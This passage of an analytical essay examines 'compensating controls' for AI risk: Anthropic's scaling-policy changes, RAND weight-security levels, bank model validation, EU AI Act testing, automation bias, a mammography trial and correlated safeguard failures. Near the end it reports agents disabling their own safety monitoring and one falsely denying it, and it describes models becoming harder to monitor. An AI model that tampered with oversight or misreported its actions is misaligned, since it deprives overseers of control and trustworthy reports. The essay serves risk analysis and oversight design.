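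Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. The earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while competitors went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Version 2.2 already had a narrower provision of this kind in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

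The main objection to version 3.0 is that people had relied on the old commitments. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, under the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. This criticism is fair even if Anthropic is right about its competitors, because a promise that lapses when competition gets harder gives little assurance in advance.

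In auditors' terms, the new policy allows risk acceptance. Anthropic may proceed when the risk from AI across the industry is high, partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of the company's safety decisions, must approve the Risk Report. The argument could not support a compensating control, because the danger from competitors' models does not offset the danger from Anthropic's. However, Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

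### Safeguards that do not exist yet

Developers may need protections that nobody can yet provide. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, sets out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND concluded that some of the measures needed for SL5 still required research and development.

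In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below RAND's highest, only in its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations concern models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and models that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Anthropic's own plan for automated research includes "moonshot" projects to protect model weights from the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April 2026.

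A developer that lacks one component may still find a compensating control if other measures block the same attack. For example, Anthropic expects it may eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection. As a step towards that, it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take almost four months, giving security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025, and even strict limits would not stop someone from carrying out a disk that holds the weights.

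A developer cannot compensate in this way for a whole security level. RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, so any combination of measures that gave comparable protection would stop the same attackers and reach the level itself. A developer that needs SL5 and cannot reach it has to accept the risk or hold the model back.

### Waiting instead of substituting

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was for safety and security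 measures to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It separately decided to delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic could have looked for a substitute, such as closer monitoring of every user. By waiting, it avoids having to show that two different safeguards are equally strong. The EU Code contains a similar option. If a model's risk is not acceptable, signatories must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. They must also add safeguards and reassess the risk before they proceed.

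Different mistakes also harm different people. If Anthropic waits longer than it needs to, it loses revenue and its customers go without a useful product, whereas much of the harm from releasing a model with a weak substitute safeguard may fall on people who had no say in the decision. Waiting is therefore better when the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can test the substitute well.

Anthropic's argument against waiting is that its competitors might not wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, its chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down. Ortutay reports that he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve correspondingly. Such a law would largely remove the objection in the countries that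 adopted it, because competitors there would have to wait too.

A pause on release leaves some risks in place, because a thief could still steal the model's weights and the developer's staff may still use the model. Anthropic also decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough.

### Judging one's own substitute

The same problem affects every substitute a developer uses under its own policy. The developer writes the requirement, decides that it cannot comply and judges the replacement. In the card industry, by contrast, the merchant does not write the standard, and an assessor who helped design a control is not allowed to assess it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether its safeguards were sufficient. They told the board and the Trust about decisions to proceed. An outside reviewer would check about once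 a year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were sound.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the evaluations, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The lapse was minor and the reason may have been good, but a merchant that misses a network scan deadline under PCI DSS cannot extend the deadline itself.

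A developer can make its judgement less arbitrary by publishing the test in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and met the goal in October. This is better evidence of equivalence than an assertion, because Anthropic tested one method against the other. However, Anthropic decided in its own report whose findings were "more substantial", a phrase that leaves room for a favourable reading.

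External review could supply the missing independence. Anthropic now requires it if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements. Johnson adds that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

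A card assessor can reject a substitute, but these reviewers can only object in public. The policy allows 30 days for comments on a report that Anthropic's executives have already approved. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further and require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as Ortutay reports.

Reviewers also need a standard to compare a substitute with. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from models that pursue unintended goals in every setting without anyone's knowledge is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An expert can judge whether the argument is convincing, but cannot check it against a required control. In version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic gave outsiders a larger role but removed much of the written standard they could have used.

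The EU Code does better here. Each company still chooses its own Security Goal, but the 25 objectives are the same for every signatory, and a public authority, the AI Office, receives the reasons for each departure. This process would come close to an independent audit only if the AI Office saw those reasons before release and tested the substitutes it doubted.

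## Human review and monitoring of models that cannot be inspected

An organisation that uses another company's AI model usually cannot examine how the supplier built it, because the supplier keeps the code or training data private. Knowledge of the model is therefore the missing safeguard, and organisations try to make up for it by testing the model's outputs, having people review its decisions and monitoring it after release. US bank supervisors were already calling such measures "compensating controls" in 2011.

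### Banks and the models they buy

Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. Supervisors want people who did not build a model to validate it, which means checking that it works as intended. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, developed guidance on validation with the Federal Reserve. The OCC (2011) recognised that a bank sometimes cannot validate a model before using it, perhaps because it has too little data. The bank should then record that the model has not been validated and tell senior managers and the model's users. The uncertainty about the model's results "should be mitigated by other compensating controls".

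Like PCI DSS, the OCC's guidance involved a required control, a constraint and documentation, but it did not ask banks to show that the substitute was as good as validation. For uncertain models, it suggested measures such as adjusting the results cautiously, giving them less weight, or using the model only alongside others. These measures limit the harm from a wrong model without showing whether it is wrong. The OCC was stricter than the card industry about deadlines. Bank staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, but the OCC wanted limits on that power, such as a deadline for finishing the work, whereas PCI DSS sets no deadline for removing a compensating control.

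For models bought from a vendor, the OCC advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which do not require access to the code. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input slightly and checks that the output changes by a sensible amount. For instance, if an applicant's income rises by $1,000, the predicted risk of default should not jump. In benchmarking, the bank runs the same cases through a second model and investigates the differences.

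The OCC warned that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". Two models built on loan records from years of low unemployment may make similar predictions and both underestimate defaults in a recession. Comparing predictions with what borrowers later did is a better test, but for long loans it takes years.

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) drops the term "compensating controls" but keeps much of the reasoning. A bank that uses a model before validating it should consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The agencies give "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to go ahead, which a card assessor might well reject as convenience. They also state that they will not criticise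 a bank for departing from the guidance, so a bank's substitute control is good practice rather than a compensating control in the strict sense.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In November, the OCC (2026) covered them in a separate framework for its examiners and suggested matching the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple program that can start payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

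*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework covers both human approval before an action takes effect ("human-in-the-loop") and monitoring by someone who can intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). PCI SSC's supplement does much the same for agents. Like the April guidance, the OCC framework creates no new requirements for banks.

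### Tests in place of training data

Companies that build products on general-purpose models face a similar problem under the EU's AI Act. Article 10 sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, including checks that the data is representative and not biased. A company that makes a recruitment tool from another firm's model cannot carry out those checks on data it has never seen. In a practitioner's guide to the Act, Standard Intelligence recommends what it calls compensating controls.

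The main compensating control is a fixed set of test cases, which the guide calls a sentinel dataset. For a recruitment tool, it could include pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's apparent sex. If the model consistently rates the men higher, the company has found a bias without seeing the data that caused it. The company also compares the model's outputs for different groups in use. It then records that it could not document the original training data and used these tests instead.

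Standard Intelligence treats a test as a genuine compensating control if it is linked to a named legal requirement. That link is necessary, and the PCI DSS worksheet also requires it, but it does not show that the test protects as well as inspection would. Testing has the advantage of measuring what the model does, which nobody can read directly from the data, but it mostly finds faults that somebody thought to look for. For example, an inspector might notice that the data contains hardly any CVs from people who changed career in their fifties, while a tester who never considered that group would probably miss the problem.

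Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. If the model mishandles 1 CV in 100, a test of 300 randomly chosen CVs has about a 5% chance of missing the fault. If it mishandles 1 in 1,000, the company would need to test about 3,000 CVs to reduce the chance of missing the fault to the same level. The guide is only one firm's reading of the Act, and a regulator could decide that tests of a model do not satisfy a rule about data.

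Suppliers also change their models, sometimes without changing the version name. Standard Intelligence therefore advises companies to stay on a fixed version where they can, to ask for a contract clause requiring 30 days' notice of model changes, and to rerun the sentinel tests every day for high-risk systems. Daily testing would catch a change much sooner than the yearly evaluation that PCI DSS requires.

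### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Some practitioners also use the term "compensating control" for measures against a bias that a developer has found but cannot fully remove. The usual measures are human review of every decision about the disadvantaged group before it takes effect and more frequent measurement of the group's outcomes. The reviewer needs the person's whole file and clear rules on when to overrule the model, because otherwise they have little basis for judging the model's answer.

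Even experts with all the material in front of them can follow a wrong suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

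The experiment did not affect any patient's care, and errors were more common than they would be with a good AI system. Radiologists may be more careful in a clinic, although rarer errors could also make them less alert. The results are still a serious problem for using human review as a substitute, because the reviewers did worst on the cases where they were most needed.

Reviewers may also have reasons not to check results carefully. The OCC observed in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending, for example, has little incentive to question an approval. The OCC advised banks to track how often staff overrule a model, since frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revision. A low rate is harder to interpret because either a good model or inattentive reviewers could produce it. An organisation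 can tell the two apart by inserting some answers it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### What proof of equivalence looks like

Breast cancer screening provides much better evidence about a substitute, although in this case AI replaces some of the human review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that scored each mammogram for risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists according to the score, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers asked whether the substitute protects as well as the original, as an auditor would ask of a compensating control, although they do not use that term.

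The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some grow quickly after a clear mammogram, but others are cancers that the screening missed.

It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may acceptably be, then test whether the results rule out anything worse. Auditors ask for "comparable" protection without giving a number, so this is a more exact version of their standard.

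The AI-supported method met the trial's standard, which was to be not unacceptably worse than the usual method. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI-supported reading also detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual method, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so AI-supported reading detected more cancers without more false alarms.

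The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% partly reflects how researchers calculate the figure. They divide the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The published rates imply that AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers at screening (about 340, compared with about 260 without AI), but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The interval cancers are therefore the safer basis for a claim of equivalence.

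The researchers also checked safety before they had the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual method, which was evidence that detection had not fallen. An organisation that introduces a substitute safeguard could likewise check early results before relying on it fully.

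Most users of AI models could not run a trial like this. The Swedish researchers could compare results with the original control, had a large number of cases, and were studying a disease in which many missed cases become apparent within a couple of years. A company that cannot see its supplier's training data has no comparison group in which it can see that data. The worst failures of advanced models are also too rare or too harmful to wait for and count. Even in Sweden, the result applies only to the AI system the researchers tested, and a new version could do better or worse.

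### When two safeguards miss the same cases

Without a single substitute of proven strength, an organisation may combine several weaker ones. Suppose that a required control misses 1 dangerous case in 100 and that two substitutes each miss 1 in 10. Whether the pair is as good as the original depends on how often they fail together:

joint miss rate = miss rate of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

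Out of 100 dangerous cases, the first substitute misses 10. If the two substitutes fail independently, the second catches 9 of those 10, so only 1 case gets past both, which matches the required control. If the second instead misses half of what the first misses, 5 cases get past both.

Separate tests would not reveal the difference, because each substitute misses 1 case in 10 overall in both situations. An assessor who multiplied the two miss rates would approve a pair much weaker than it looked. A report on safeguards for advanced models from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers testing safeguards both individually and together, because parts that work in isolation can still leave weaknesses in the combined system.

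Human review of a model's answers is especially likely to share the model's failures. The least experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were wrong about 20% of the time when the AI was right, and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the same rates apply. A manager who assumed a constant 20% error rate would expect the reviewer to miss two of the model's errors, but the reviewer would miss eight.

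An organisation can make shared failures less likely by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, though this takes more of their time. It can also choose a benchmark model built on different data. According to the revised bank guidance, the combined risk of a group of models similarly depends partly on whether they share data, assumptions or methods.

### Monitoring as models change

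Developers of the most advanced models monitor what their models do and, where possible, the reasoning the models write out as they work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this oversight is getting more difficult. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and the institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning.

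A monitor can therefore become weaker without anyone changing it. If a newer model doubles the first substitute's miss rate to 20 in 100, and the second still misses half of those, 10 dangerous cases in 100 get through instead of 5. The assessor's report on the previous model would still show the old figure. The Frontier Model Forum expects some safeguards to become less effective over time. Developers should retest their monitoring whenever the model changes.

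Monitoring also fails if the monitored system can interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

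Two cases show why calculating risk as if safeguards were independent can be badly wrong, though they don't show how common the problem is. If one safeguard is an agent's good behaviour and the other is a monitor, both fail when the agent turns off the monitor. AI developers need to protect their monitors from tampering, as Company XYZ protected its sudo settings, and to check separately that the monitors are still running.

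Safeguards that fall short of equivalence can still be worth having. In the example with shared failures, adding the second substitute cuts missed cases from 10 in 100 to 5, provided that the organisation keeps the safeguards separate and tests them regularly. A fair objection, from the OCC's 2011 guidance, is that cautious adjustments can discourage a bank from improving the model itself. An organisation can guard against this by reporting the shortfall openly. In the example, it would report that its two substitutes let through 5 dangerous cases in 100 where the required control would let through 1, and someone with the authority to accept that difference would have to decide whether to do so.
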